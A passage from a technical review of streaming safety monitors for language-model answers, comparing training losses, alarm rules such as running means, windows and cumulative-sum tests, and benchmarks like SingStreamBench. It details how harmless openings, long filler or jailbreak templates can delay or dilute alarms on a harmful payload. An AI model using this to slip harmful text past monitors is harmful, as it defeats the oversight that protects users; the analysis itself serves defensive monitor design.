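The temperature $\tau$ controls how sharply the weight concentrates on the highest scores. The probe on Claude Sonnet 4 used $\tau = 1$. The sums start at token 16, where the first full window ends.

Suppose the probe already gives the introduction a smoothed logit of $-4$ and the payload $4$. With equal weights, the introduction gets 75% of the weight in the harmful answer. With exponential weights it gets about 0.1%, so the wrong "unsafe" labels on it hardly matter. In a safe answer where every token scores $-4$, the exponential weights are all equal and the introduction keeps its 75%. The probe therefore learns about the introduction almost entirely from the nine safe answers, and the best score there falls from 0.10 to nearly 0. This gives the developers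 nearly the same effect as onset labels without having to find the onset.

This works only if the training set contains safe answers with similar openings. If the monitor gives a high score to the name of a poison in the opening of a harmful answer, the loss weights that token heavily with the label "unsafe", which reinforces the high score. Correcting this requires a safe answer that mentions the same poison, where a high score also leads to a large weight but the label is "safe".

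The Sing Team see a related problem at the start of training, when the scores are still close to arbitrary. A token that happens to score high gets a large weight, and the loss can amplify the accident. Their own weights use the probability $p_t$ instead of the logit, together with a factor $\beta$ between 0 and 1:

$$\alpha_t = \frac{e^{\beta p_t/\kappa}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\beta p_{t'}/\kappa}}.$$

Here $\kappa$ is the temperature. The factor $\beta$ grows with the spread of the probe's scores across a batch of training answers. Early in training, when the scores are all similar, $\beta$ is close to 0 and all the tokens in an answer count almost equally. During this period, SingProbe is trained on the same forecasting target as a monitor that uses plain whole-answer labels. Later, the weights shift towards the tokens that look most harmful.

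How far the weights shift depends on the temperature $\kappa$, because probabilities can differ by at most 1 while logits have no such limit. With the scores from the example and $\beta = 1$, the harmful answer's introduction keeps 53% of the weight at $\kappa = 1$ but only about 0.02% at $\kappa = 0.1$. Depending on the temperature, the method can therefore behave almost like equal weighting or almost like *Constitutional Classifiers++*.

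### Labelling only the two ends

*Kelp* starts from the simplest way of using a whole-answer label, which is to apply it at the last token only. The paper argues that this encourages late alarms and leaves the scores before the last token unconstrained, although a single high score among them would block the answer. Its alternative assumes that answers start benign and, if they turn harmful at all, stay harmful. The first $N$ tokens of every answer get the label "safe" and the last $N$ get the label of the whole answer:

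$$L_{\text{ends}} = \frac{1}{2N}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{N} \operatorname{CE}(0, p_t) + \sum_{t=T-N+1}^{T} \operatorname{CE}(y, p_t)\right].$$

By default $N = 10$. In the 400-token answer, tokens 1 to 10 are labeled "safe", tokens 391 to 400 "unsafe", and the 380 in between, including the first 90 tokens of the payload, have no label.

Two further terms shape the scores in the middle. One is the average size of the change in score from each token to the next, which discourages scores that jump up and down. The other is meant to penalise falls, so that the score never returns to safe after harm has appeared. The printed formula for this second term penalises rises, but the explanation beside it describes penalising falls, so the sign is probably a misprint.

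When an answer goes straight to the harmful procedure, its first ten tokens are wrongly labeled safe. This trains the monitor to treat the first ten tokens of every answer as safe.

*PlugGuard*, the later version of the paper, renames the system and describes the loss as a way to encourage consistency with a policy of stopping once harm appears. Its summary no longer mentions the assumption that answers start out harmless.

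### Building the onset into the data

In the loss that Lenin and colleagues use, each token has its onset label $y_t$ and a weight $w_t$:

$$L = \frac{1}{W}\sum_t w_t \operatorname{CE}(y_t, p_t), \qquad W = \sum_t w_t.$$

When an answer has safe text before the harm, tokens within 16 positions of the onset have weight $\lambda$ in the loss, and all other tokens have weight 1. In the example, the extra weight covers tokens 285 to 317, so it increases the penalty both for an alarm just before the onset and for a missed alarm just after it. The first payload token is labeled "unsafe" even if it is a neutral word such as "First", and so is a token that straddles the onset. Since many safe sentences start with the same words, the monitor can't give such words a score of 1 without also raising false alarms.

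In the first training phase, with $\lambda = 5$, these labels didn't prevent the prompt shortcut, because so few of the unsafe answers had a harmless opening.

For the second phase, Lenin and colleagues produced 106,043 new answers, about half of them unsafe. Of the unsafe answers, 27,280 (51.2%) begin with a safe passage such as a restatement, a caveat, a refusal or an overview. The safe passage and the harmful continuation were separate pieces of generated text, so the exact point where the harmful text starts is known without a judge having to find it. Because such transitions were now 23 times as common, the developers lowered $\lambda$ to 3.

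Every safe answer in this set is paired with an unsafe answer to the same request, generated by the same model and similar in vocabulary and length. In an earlier experiment, Lenin and colleagues relabelled 19,033 borderline answers as safe without adding matched unsafe ones. The rate of false alarms halved, but the share of harmful answers that the guard caught fell by 17 percentage points. They take this fall as a sign that the guard had begun to treat whole topics as safe. A training set full of harmless openings could conceivably have the same effect if too few of them led to harmful text.

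### What a slow rise costs in training

A monitor trained under any of these schemes can give the introduction a low score. The schemes differ much more in how heavily they penalize a score that then stays low for too long. For example, a monitor might give harmless text a logit of $-4$ and harmful text a logit of $4$, but stay at $-4$ for the first 20 tokens of the payload. Each of those tokens would then have a cross-entropy of about 4.02 instead of 0.02. The table shows how much this would increase the loss on the 400-token answer, using the formulas above. The total for whole-answer labels is divided by the number of tokens, and the logits for *Constitutional Classifiers++* are assumed to be already smoothed.

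| Training scheme | Treatment of the 300 opening tokens | Added loss from a 20-token delay |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-answer labels, equal weights (Constitutional Classifiers) | Unsafe | 0.20 |
| Boundary found by sampling, equal weights (Qwen3Guard-Stream) | Safe | 0.20 |
| Onset labels, $\lambda = 5$ (HaloGuard 2.0, first phase) | Safe | 0.66 |
| Onset labels, $\lambda = 3$ (HaloGuard 2.0, second phase) | Safe | 0.46 |
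| Exponential weights on logits (Constitutional Classifiers++) | Unsafe, with almost no weight | 0.001 |
| Weights on probabilities, $\kappa = 1$ (SingProbe) | Unsafe, with reduced weight | 0.28 |
| Weights on probabilities, $\kappa = 0.1$ (SingProbe) | Unsafe, with almost no weight | 0.0003 |
| Labels at the two ends (Kelp) | First ten safe, the rest unlabelled | 0 |

These figures measure how strongly each loss discourages a delay on this one answer. They don't predict how quickly the trained monitors react, which also depends on the data and on the monitor's design.

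Whole-answer labels do as well here as the Qwen Team's labels, even though they mark 300 harmless tokens as unsafe, because both schemes label the payload the same way, and the delay occurs in the payload. Mislabelling the opening trains the monitor to predict harm during the opening, but it doesn't in itself reduce the penalty for a slow rise in its score afterwards. The 0.20 for the Qwen Team's labels assumes that the boundary is placed exactly at token 301. If the team's two tests placed it ten tokens later, the first ten tokens of the delay would count as correct.

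HaloGuard 2.0's extra weight protects best against a short delay, because 17 of the 20 delayed tokens fall within the weighted stretch. Beyond that stretch, a missed token is penalized no more than any other. The protection is also limited by the openings used in training. Training a guard only on one-sentence caveats does not directly correct it for being slow after a story of several hundred tokens.

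The exponential weights in *Constitutional Classifiers++* do almost nothing to discourage a short delay between the start of the payload and the probe's first high score. They give low-scoring tokens little weight, whether those tokens belong to the harmless introduction or the payload. This removes the penalty for a low score on the introduction, but it also means the first 20 harmful tokens hardly affect the loss as long as the probe gives a high score somewhere later in the payload.

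This loss penalizes false alarms far more heavily. If one token of an otherwise quiet 400-token safe answer reaches a smoothed logit of 4, the loss rises by about 3.5, compared with 0.01 under equal weights. Missing a harmful answer completely also adds about 4. The loss therefore trains the probe to catch each harmful answer eventually and to avoid false alarms, but does very little to make it fire early in the payload. This may be a reasonable choice for a system that must rarely refuse ordinary requests, and the paper justifies the heavy penalty on false alarms on the grounds that one flag blocks everything after it.

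The paper's tests don't show how much delay this permits. Smoothing and weighting each reduced the share of attacks that succeeded, and using both reduced it most. But the tests counted an attack as stopped if the probe flagged it at any point, so a flag at the start of the payload would have scored the same as one near its end.

Smoothing adds a further small delay. If the logits switch from $-4$ to $4$ when the payload begins, the 16-token average reaches 0 after eight payload tokens and 2 (a probability of 0.88) after twelve. Without a harmless opening, the first full window would contain only payload tokens and average 4. The delay stops growing once the opening is 16 tokens long, because older scores drop out of the window. In deployment, the probe instead uses an exponential moving average, in which older scores fade gradually.

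*Kelp* doesn't require the score to rise before the last ten tokens. Its smoothness term doesn't either, because a score that climbs from $-4$ to $4$ without falling back changes by 8 in total, whether it climbs at token 301, at token 380 or gradually in between. A monitor could therefore keep its score low through the first 90 tokens of the payload without increasing the loss. In practice, there is some benefit to raising the score sooner, because answers differ in length and the text doesn't show which ten tokens will be the last. A comparison by the Sing Team on the same data and base model is consistent with this account. Its reproduction of Kelp distinguished harmful tokens from harmless ones less accurately than monitors trained with either of the score-weighted losses.

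A monitor may react quickly even if its loss doesn't penalise delay. It can learn to recognise harmful procedures from the many answers that begin with one, and may then also recognise those that follow a long introduction. If it doesn't, a loss that ignores delay will do little to correct this.

None of these losses compares the same payload with and without an opening, which is what the definition of lulling requires. Developers could add a term that does, for instance

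$$L_{\text{lull}} = \sum_k \max\big(0,\; s_k(\varnothing) - s_k(b)\big),$$

which is positive whenever the opening lowers the score on the payload. The training pairs would be easy to make. The Sing Team already produce them for their benchmark by placing background information or a disclaimer in front of an existing harmful answer, though they use the results for testing and not for training.

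## Does a long harmless opening weaken the alarm once the harm begins?

A harmless opening can delay the alarm in two ways. It can lead the monitor to give the payload lower scores. The opening's low scores can also offset the payload's high scores when the decision rule combines them. This second effect is arithmetic, so one can calculate it without running a monitor.

### One answer under seven rules

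In an example with invented figures, a monitor scores each token of a 1,000-token answer. The first 900 tokens are harmless and score 0.05 each, and the last 100 are harmful and score 0.90 each. Real scores are never this uniform.

A *running mean* averages all the scores so far. By the end of the answer it has reached only

$$\frac{900 \times 0.05 + 100 \times 0.90}{1000} = 0.135,$$

so a rule that stops the answer at a mean of 0.5 never fires. More generally, suppose the opening has $n$ tokens with score $a$, the payload's tokens score $b$, and the threshold $\theta$ lies between the two. The mean reaches the threshold after

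$$k = n\,\frac{\theta - a}{b - \theta}$$

payload tokens. With the scores above, $k = 1.125\,n$, which is 1,013 tokens after a 900-token opening. Doubling the opening doubles the wait.

A *sliding window* averages only the most recent scores. When a 50-token window contains $k$ payload tokens, its average is $(0.05(50-k) + 0.90k)/50$, which passes 0.5 at $k = 27$. This 27-token delay is the same for any opening of 50 tokens or more.

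An *exponential moving average* mixes each new score with the previous average:

$$E_t = \alpha p_t + (1-\alpha)E_{t-1}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, the exponential moving average passes 0.5 at the second payload token. *Constitutional Classifiers++* uses this average in deployment because it requires storing only one number between tokens, while a window requires storing all its recent scores.

Other rules don't average the scores. A *maximum* rule fires on any single score above its threshold, so with a threshold of 0.85 it fires on the first payload token. A *run* rule requires several high scores in a row. The multilingual version of HaloGuard 2.0 requires three of at least 0.675, so it would fire on the third payload token. The English version has a single-score threshold of 0.975, but it also fires on two consecutive scores of at least 0.70, so payload tokens scoring 0.90 would trigger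 it on the second token. SCM, the monitor by Li and colleagues, keeps a *count* of flagged tokens over the whole answer and, in its main setting, fires on the fourth.

| Rule | Payload tokens needed after the 900-token opening | Payload tokens needed with no opening |
|---|---|---|
| Running mean, threshold 0.5 | 1,013 (the payload has 100) | 1 |
| 50-token window, threshold 0.5 | 27 | 1 |
| Exponential moving average, $\alpha = 0.5$, threshold 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
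| Maximum, threshold 0.85 | 1 | 1 |
| Three in a row of at least 0.675 | 3 | 3 |
| Four flagged tokens anywhere | 4 | 4 |
| One of at least 0.975, or two in a row of at least 0.70 | 2 | 2 |

The window's figure for an answer with no harmless opening assumes that the window averages whatever tokens are available. Of these rules, only the running mean and the window give a weaker alarm after a harmless opening.

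SCM's count has the opposite problem because it never resets, so false flags in a long opening move it toward the alarm threshold. If the monitor wrongly flagged one harmless token in 300, independently, a 900-token opening would collect three flags on average, and about 35% of harmless answers of that length would reach four. A rule that required four flags in a row would almost never fire on them.

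Lenin and colleagues avoided long runs and window averages in their English guard because a rule that needs ten high scores in a row can't fire on a harmful answer of three tokens. This failure is hard to see in benchmark averages because such short answers are rare in most test sets. They considered only rules that could fire on an answer of one to three tokens, and chose the two thresholds by searching in steps of 0.025 on the six public benchmarks they also report. When they picked the thresholds on one half of each benchmark and tested on the other half, the average F1 was 83.3 instead of 83.6, so the search seems to have overfitted very little. But the benchmarks count an alarm anywhere in a harmful answer as correct, so the search didn't favor thresholds that trigger the alarm soon after the harm begins.

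### What the maximum costs

The maximum rule is the fastest in the example, but one mistaken score anywhere in a harmless answer is enough to stop it. Suppose each harmless token has a chance $q$ of 1 in 100,000 of triggering a false alarm, independently of the others. Over $n$ tokens the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1 - (1-q)^n,$$

which is about 0.1% for 100 tokens, 1% for 1,000 and 9.5% for 10,000. These numbers are illustrations too, but they show that a threshold that works for short answers may interrupt too many long ones. To keep false alarms to 0.1% of 1,000-token answers, the monitor could afford a rate of only one in a million tokens.

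In practice the errors aren't independent, because neighbouring scores depend on nearly the same text. Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, studied monitors for hallucinations, which are statements in a model's answer that its sources don't support. One monitor's scores for consecutive tokens had a correlation of 0.94 on text without hallucinations. False alarms therefore tend to cluster, and a long answer has fewer separate chances of triggering a false alarm than the formula assumes.

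Clustering also makes run rules, which wait for several high scores in a row, less useful. Suppose one harmless token in 10,000 gets too high a score. If the errors were independent, a given token and the next would both score too high about once in 100 million. If nine out of ten mistaken scores were followed by another, this would happen about once in 11,000, and waiting for a second high score would hardly reduce false alarms.

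One remedy is to set the threshold using complete answers. *Detect Early, Escalate Rarely*, a 2026 paper on detecting AI-generated video, proves that this also controls false alarms at every earlier stopping point. To apply the method to text, a company would record the highest score in each of many harmless answers and choose a threshold that only 1% of these maxima exceed. The highest score so far can never fall, so the monitor would interrupt at most 1% of such answers, counting interruptions at any point. The guarantee depends on new answers resembling those used to set the threshold, so it could fail for harmless answers that are much longer.

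A threshold that is easy to cross can cause many false alarms. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) describes ResponseGuard, which reads an answer one sentence at a time and stops it at the first score above the threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, it interrupted 28.5% of benign answers. The paper uses this setting to stop harmful answers early, and notes that a company with a strict limit on false alarms would have to miss more of them.

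### Adding up evidence without storing up innocence

A payload may produce many moderately high scores but no very high one. A maximum rule with a high threshold would miss it, and in a running mean, the low scores from a long harmless opening would offset the later, higher ones. The *cumulative-sum test*, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954 for quality control, avoids both problems.

The ideal version adds up log-likelihood ratios, which measure how much more probable each observation is after the change than before it. Because these ratios are usually unknown, Itkin uses the monitor's own scores. Each score $p_t$ becomes a log-odds value, $\ell_t = \ln\big(p_t/(1-p_t)\big)$. The test subtracts a reference value $c$ and adds the result to a sum that can't fall below zero:

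$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + \ell_t - c), \qquad S_0 = 0.$$

The alarm goes off when $S_t$ reaches a threshold $h$. Itkin sets $c$ halfway between the average log-odds of clean tokens and that of hallucinated tokens.

In the 1,000-token example, the log-odds are about $-2.94$ for the opening and $2.20$ for the payload, so $c$ is about $-0.37$. Each opening token would lower the sum by 2.57, but the sum can't fall below zero, so it stays there throughout the opening. Each payload token then raises it by 2.57, and with $h = 6$ the alarm goes off at the third payload token. It would also go off at the third payload token if the opening had 90 tokens, 9,000 tokens or none.

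Without the reset, the 900 harmless tokens would take the sum to about $-2{,}314$, and the payload would need 903 tokens to bring it back to zero. The reset prevents this by keeping the sum from falling below zero during the opening. $S_t$ equals the ordinary running total minus its lowest value so far. This is the same as considering every possible onset and keeping the one that makes the text since then look most harmful.

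The last reset before the alarm therefore also gives an estimate of the onset. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, a 2026 paper, runs the test over a prompt's tokens and uses the last reset to estimate where an adversarial ending begins.

The cumulative sum test also catches weaker payloads. If every payload token scored 0.60, the sum would reach 6 after eight tokens, while neither the maximum rule at 0.85 nor HaloGuard 2.0's rule would ever fire. But with these settings any score above about 0.41 raises the sum, so harmless passages can also trigger the test. Eight tokens at 0.60 in a lesson on overdose prevention, for example, would stop the answer.

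The reference value therefore matters a lot. *SafeDream* (2026) applies the test to the turns of a conversation and sets the reference at the average log-odds of benign conversations. The expected step on benign text is then zero, so in a long enough conversation the sum will eventually cross any threshold by chance. This may matter little over a dozen turns, but the same reference would be a poor choice for an answer of several thousand tokens. Itkin's halfway point avoids the problem by making the average step on clean text negative.

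Theory also gives a limit on how fast any rule can be. If $\gamma$ is the average number of clean tokens between false alarms, and $D$ is the average evidence that each token supplies after the change, then for large $\gamma$ the worst-case average delay of any rule is at least about

$$\frac{\ln \gamma}{D}.$$

The length of the opening doesn't appear in this formula. Allowing only one false alarm every 10,000 tokens, instead of one every 100, doubles the minimum delay. For the signals in Itkin's data, the minimum delay is about 1.3 tokens at one false alarm per 100 tokens.

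The monitors that Itkin tested were much slower. Of the 2,700 answers in the test set, 943 contained a hallucination that people had marked. At one false alarm per 100 clean tokens, a linear classifier that judged tokens one by one fired an average of 30.8 tokens after the hallucination began, counting only the cases it caught. A more flexible classifier on the same signals gave better scores, which cut the delay by about 13 tokens to 17.9. Adding the cumulative sum to that classifier cut it by another 4.5, to 13.4.

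These delays make the monitors look better than they would be in practice. At this setting, none of the monitors for which Itkin lists catch rates caught more than 40% of the onsets. The setting also allows a false alarm every 100 tokens, which is far too many for a monitor that blocks answers, since the answers averaged about 120 tokens. Itkin calculates that a monitor would need a false-alarm rate of about one in 10,000 tokens to interrupt only 1% of clean answers. The results concern hallucinations rather than harmful instructions, but they suggest that a developer with slow alarms should improve the scores before changing the decision rule.

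### Probes that learned from short texts

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest measurements of how length affects detection. They trained probes on short prompts to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks, then tested them on prompts that averaged over 900,000 tokens. They made the long prompts by combining short requests with code from public repositories, placing the harmful request at the start, at the end or just before the last repository.

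| Method | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention-weighted mean | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Exponential moving average, highest value | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Highest-scoring single tokens | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Weighted mean of 10-token windows, highest value | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
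| Attention-weighted mean, trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

The plain mean fails as the arithmetic predicts. An attention-weighted mean gives some tokens more weight than others, but enough filler can still outweigh them. If each harmful token had 1,000 times the weight of a harmless one, 100 harmful tokens would hold 99% of the total weight after a 900-token opening but only 10% among 900,000 harmless tokens. The attention probe's poor result on these very long prompts therefore doesn't mean it would miss a payload after an opening of ordinary length.

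The rule based on the highest-scoring single tokens missed none of the long attacks, but it wrongly flagged 44% of the harmless long prompts that Kramár and colleagues built by adding code to ordinary short coding requests. It flagged 1.9% of such requests without the added code.

A probe that takes the highest average over 10-token windows did nearly as well as the attention probe trained on long prompts. It avoids training on long prompts, which cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. Kramár and colleagues chose the windowed probe for their further experiments.

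Averaging can't explain every failure on long text. Kramár and colleagues also had ordinary language models judge each prompt directly. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite missed 11.4% of the short attacks and 55.4% of the long ones, even though no rule was averaging its token scores. The larger Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 8.6% of the short attacks and 6.1% of the long ones. Some classifiers evidently get worse at recognising harm when a lot of harmless text surrounds it, which a better decision rule would not fix.

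Kramár and colleagues ran these experiments on prompts and did not test whether a probe could flag a model's answer partway through. The harmful request sometimes came at the start, so the results measure the effect of surrounding text in general, not specifically of a harmless opening.

The mean can also work well. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) compared several ways of combining information from individual tokens in probes on Llama-3.3-70B. The mean and two kinds of weighted average did best, while a probe that read only the last token did consistently poorly. The mean probably did well because signs of high stakes appear throughout much of a conversation, whereas a late payload may occupy a tenth of an answer.

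### Evidence that fades by the last token

A probe that reads only the last token relies on the model's internal state at that token to summarise everything before it. Doda (2026), in *Before the Last Token*, examined how this fails on prompts, using probes that read the model's activations at the final token of a request, before any answer begins. Trained on plain harmful and harmless requests, the probes caught about 95% of new plain harmful requests in each of three models. When Doda wrapped the same requests in known jailbreak templates, the catch rates in the three models fell to 72%, 87% and 64%.

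The three probes missed 696 wrapped requests in total. Doda could locate the original request inside the prompt in 279 of these, and in all 279 the probe detected harm at the request but no longer did at the final token. Widening the probe sixteenfold did not reliably help. Detection rose from 72% to 78% in one model, hardly changed in another and fell from 64% to 56% in the third.

An obvious fix is to take the highest score over all positions. This flagged every jailbreak, but it also flagged every harmless prompt from XSTest, a collection of safe requests that sound dangerous. On one model, the harmless prompts had an average final-token score of 0.229 and an average highest score of 0.998. The probes were trained only on final tokens, so their scores at other positions may be unreliable. A streaming monitor trained on every position should be less affected.

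Doda got better results by looking at the whole sequence of activations. This method fits one statistical model to harmful requests and another to harmless ones, then checks which fits a new sequence better. It caught 97% to 98% of the jailbreaks and flagged 6% to 15% of the XSTest prompts. However, it divides the difference in fit by the length of the sequence, so a long harmless passage could dilute the score much as it dilutes a running mean. Doda leaves tests that control for length to future work and presents the method as a diagnostic tool, not a finished defence.

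In a delayed-payload attack the harmful text comes after the opening, so there may be no later text to make the evidence fade. A monitor that scores every token and never withdraws an alarm could also fire before the evidence fades. Doda's finding is more worrying when a monitor reads only the last position of a finished answer, because a harmless closing paragraph could hide the payload.

### Text outside the reading window

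A decision rule can use only the monitor's scores, and a guard model may not process all of a long answer. HaloGuard 2.0 was trained on inputs of up to 2,048 tokens, including its instructions, the request and the answer. Lenin and colleagues report that a payload placed after long harmless filler could evade an earlier model in the same line.

For longer answers, they score two windows, one anchored at the start of the answer and one at the end, and take the higher score wherever the windows overlap. A guard that read only one end would miss a payload at the other. Together the windows cover about twice the training length. In a finished answer of 6,000 tokens, two windows of 2,048 tokens would leave about 1,900 tokens in the middle unread, or more if the instructions and the request take up part of each window.

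The end of the answer keeps moving while the model writes, so a second window that moved with it would cover every token at some point, including those that end up in the middle. Lenin and colleagues don't specify how often the window moves, and they report no separate test of two-window scoring on long answers. They measured speed only up to 1,024 tokens into an answer.

If a long opening lowers the guard's scores on the payload, starting the guard's window after the opening should remove that effect. But the guard would also lose useful context, such as a list of materials that the payload refers to only by number.

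The length limit also affects what the guard learns. Lenin and colleagues excluded an unsafe training answer from the loss if shortening it to fit the limit removed the harmful passage. This keeps the guard from learning to treat the remaining harmless text as unsafe, but it also means the guard learns nothing from the answers in which the harm starts latest.

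## What do tests with harmless openings show?

A test of whether a harmless opening delays an alarm needs answers that start safely and turn harmful at a known point. Ideally, it also includes the same harmful text without the opening. SingStreamBench has both kinds of answers. Ant Group's Sing Team published it alongside the team's own monitor in *SingProbe Technical Report*.

### Six tiers of test cases

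The Sing Team took requests and answers from existing safety datasets, among them BeaverTails, WildGuard and XSTest. Three judge models checked the safety label of each pair, and the team kept only the pairs on which all three agreed with it. It then built six tiers of test cases, using the same three models to write the added text:

| Tier | Request | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Original | Original |
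| 1 | Unsafe | Safe refusal |
| 2 | Original | Safe opening, then a safe continuation |
| 3 | Original | Background or a disclaimer, then the unsafe answer |
| 4 | Background text, then the original request | Original unsafe answer |
| 5 | One unsafe question combined with one to three safe ones | Safe answers, then the unsafe answer |

The team located each onset of harm with its sentence-by-sentence search, using Kimi-K2.6 as the judge. An answer counts as safe only if the judge passes every prefix. SingStreamBench has 210 cases, which people also checked. The larger version, SingStreamBench-Full, has 2,428.

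Tier 3 is the most direct test of a delayed payload because it changes only the beginning of the answer. If a monitor then scores the harmful text differently, the added background or disclaimer must be the reason. Tier 5 can have a longer opening, since the model may answer three ordinary questions before the dangerous one. But it also turns the request into a numbered list, so if a monitor misses the payload, either the list or the safe answers could be the cause. Tier 4 helps separate these causes by complicating the request without changing the answer.

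A monitor could catch every harmful answer in tiers 3 and 5 by treating all disclaimers and background passages as signs of harm. To control for this, the team built tier 2 by taking answers with a safe opening and having a model continue them safely from the end of that opening. A monitor that flags such openings will therefore stop harmless answers in tier 2. This control is stricter than the matched pairs of Lenin and colleagues, whose two answers share a request but not necessarily an opening.

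### What the two scores measure

The Sing Team compare monitors by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen unsafe item scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one, with ties counting as half:

$$\text{AUC} = P(s^+ > s^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s^+ = s^-).$$

A perfect ranking gives an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. *Response-level* AUC measures how well whole answers are ranked, using each answer's highest token score. *Token-level* AUC measures how well single tokens are ranked, and counts every token before the onset as safe.

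A late alarm doesn't lower response-level AUC as long as the score eventually rises. It lowers token-level AUC, but so does an early alarm. Suppose a test set has equal numbers of harmful and safe answers. Harmful answers have a 100-token harmless opening followed by a 100-token payload, and safe answers have 300 tokens. One monitor gives a high score to every token of the harmful answers, so it fires 100 tokens too soon. Another gives a high score only from the 26th payload token, so it fires 25 tokens late. Both give low scores to all other tokens. Both monitors have a response-level AUC of 1 and a token-level AUC of 0.875, although the first would interrupt harmless text and the second would let harmful text through.

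AUC also doesn't depend on the threshold a company would have to set, so it doesn't measure the leakage or the share of safe answers that a monitor would interrupt in use.

### Results on SingStreamBench

The comparison includes Qwen3Guard-Stream, a separate guard model from the Qwen Team, and several probes that the Sing Team trained. Four of the probes run on Ling-3.0-flash and differ only in their training objective. The figures for Qwen3Guard-Stream are for its strict mode, which counts "controversial" text as unsafe.

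| Monitor | SingStreamBench, response-level | SingStreamBench, token-level | SingStreamBench-Full, token-level | FineHarm, token-level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Stream 4B | 0.967 | 0.890 | 0.853 | 0.954 |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream 8B | 0.962 | 0.868 | 0.845 | 0.955 |
| Probe, equal weights | 0.968 | 0.918 | 0.904 | 0.947 |
| Probe, Constitutional Classifiers++ loss | 0.988 | 0.953 | 0.934 | 0.956 |
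| Probe, Kelp loss | 0.994 | 0.909 | 0.898 | 0.951 |
| SingProbe on Ling-3.0-flash | 0.992 | 0.960 | 0.929 | 0.955 |
| SingProbe on Ling-3.0-tiny | 0.994 | 0.953 | 0.934 | 0.957 |

All the monitors score similarly on FineHarm, the dataset by Li and colleagues in which harm is spread through the answers. Qwen3Guard-Stream 8B and SingProbe on Ling-3.0-flash both have a token-level score of 0.955. On SingStreamBench, Qwen3Guard-Stream drops to 0.868 while SingProbe scores 0.960, a difference that a developer who tested only on FineHarm would have missed.

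The scores don't establish that harmless openings impair the guard but not the probe, because the Sing Team reports only totals over all six tiers, even in the appendix. Comparing tier 3 with the same harmful answers in their original form would measure the effect of the opening alone.

Timing can't explain all of the guard's decline, either. The response-level AUC of Qwen3Guard-Stream 8B fell from 0.993 on FineHarm to 0.962 on SingStreamBench and 0.937 on the full set. A late alarm alone doesn't change this figure, so the guard must have more often scored harmful answers below safe ones. It may have missed some payloads altogether, or given high scores to refusals in tier 1 or safe continuations in tier 2.

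The probes' lead does not come mainly from the size of the underlying model. Ling-3.0-flash has 124 billion parameters, far more than Qwen3Guard-Stream, but the Sing Team also attached SingProbe to 28 other models. On the smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, SingProbe reached a token-level AUC of 0.947 on SingStreamBench, well above either size of Qwen3Guard-Stream. Across all 29 models, its AUC ranged from 0.914 to 0.960.

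The training data may matter more. Kimi-K2.6, which marked the onsets in the benchmark, also helped label the probes' training examples. The probes therefore learned a definition of harm close to the one in the test, while Qwen3Guard-Stream learned the Qwen Team's. All the probes in the table have this advantage, including those trained with other developers' loss functions.

SingProbe is the builder's own monitor, but it only slightly outperforms the Constitutional Classifiers++ loss. On Ling-3.0-flash, SingProbe is ahead by 0.007 on the 210 checked cases and behind by 0.005 on the full set. If the six tiers were equal in size, each would have only 35 checked cases, so a few answers could explain the difference.

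The probe with the Kelp loss has the highest response-level AUC of the four matched probes and the lowest token-level AUC. It detects harmful answers well but is weaker at locating the harm within them, which fits a loss that labels only the two ends of an answer. This comparison does not fully test Kelp, because the Sing Team combined Kelp's loss with SingProbe's architecture and the original also has a component that carries a running memory of risk from token to token. In an experiment in *Kelp* on requests from WildGuard, the loss and the memory worked much better together than alone. A simple probe had an F1 of 0.50. Adding only the loss lowered it to 0.41, adding only the memory raised it to 0.51, and adding both raised it to 0.83. On the other three collections of requests, the loss helped by itself.

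### Answers that the monitored model wrote

In tier 3, one model wrote the opening and usually another wrote the harmful text, so the style may change between the two parts in a way it wouldn't if one model had written the whole answer. A probe also has to read the activations of a model that wrote neither part, and these may differ from the activations that model would produce while writing.

Kelp's developers at Alibaba built StreamGuardBench to avoid this second problem. They gave requests from four safety collections to five text models and five models that also accept images, and saved each model's answers, for a total of 268,000 request-answer pairs. A probe can therefore be tested on text from the model it monitors. Accuracy usually fell slightly when the developers trained Kelp on other models' answers instead of the monitored model's own. For Qwen3-8B, training on answers from its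 larger relative Qwen3-14B worked almost as well as training on its own, but training on answers from a Llama model worked notably worse. The losses were largest when the probe had to judge every token.

StreamGuardBench can't show whether an alarm comes at the right time, because Kimi-K2 labelled only whole answers. In the benchmark's streaming test, an answer counts as flagged if any token triggers the alarm. Kelp's F1 on the WildGuard requests was 0.85 when only the last token counted and 0.83 in the streaming test. For ShieldHead, an earlier probe that the developers reproduced, the score fell from 0.59 to 0.33. Here again, the benchmark's developers built one of the monitors being scored, Kelp, and they trained it separately for each of the four collections.

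The Sing Team also tried SingProbe on answers that the underlying model wrote during the test. These answers had no labels, so the team compared each detector with the majority verdict of three others. With Ling-3.0-flash, SingProbe had the highest average F1 of the four detectors, 0.65, compared with 0.52 for Qwen3Guard-Stream 8B. With Ling-3.0-tiny, SingProbe came last with 0.47, while Qwen3Guard-Stream 8B again scored 0.52. On SingStreamBench, however, the two versions of SingProbe were almost equal, and both were far ahead of Qwen3Guard-Stream.

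Few of these answers were unsafe, so a handful of errors could change the F1 scores a lot. The majority verdict of the other detectors could also be wrong. The test used a fixed threshold of 0.5, whereas AUC doesn't depend on a threshold. Even so, a high score on SingStreamBench evidently doesn't guarantee good decisions on new answers.

### Short openings in StreamSafe

Yu and colleagues at Fudan University and Shanghai AI Laboratory built the StreamSafe dataset to train and test their monitor, SentGuard. StreamSafe has 62,000 complete and partial conversations, some of them from Aegis 2.0, a public dataset. For the rest, the researchers generated potentially harmful requests and obtained a safe and an unsafe answer to each.

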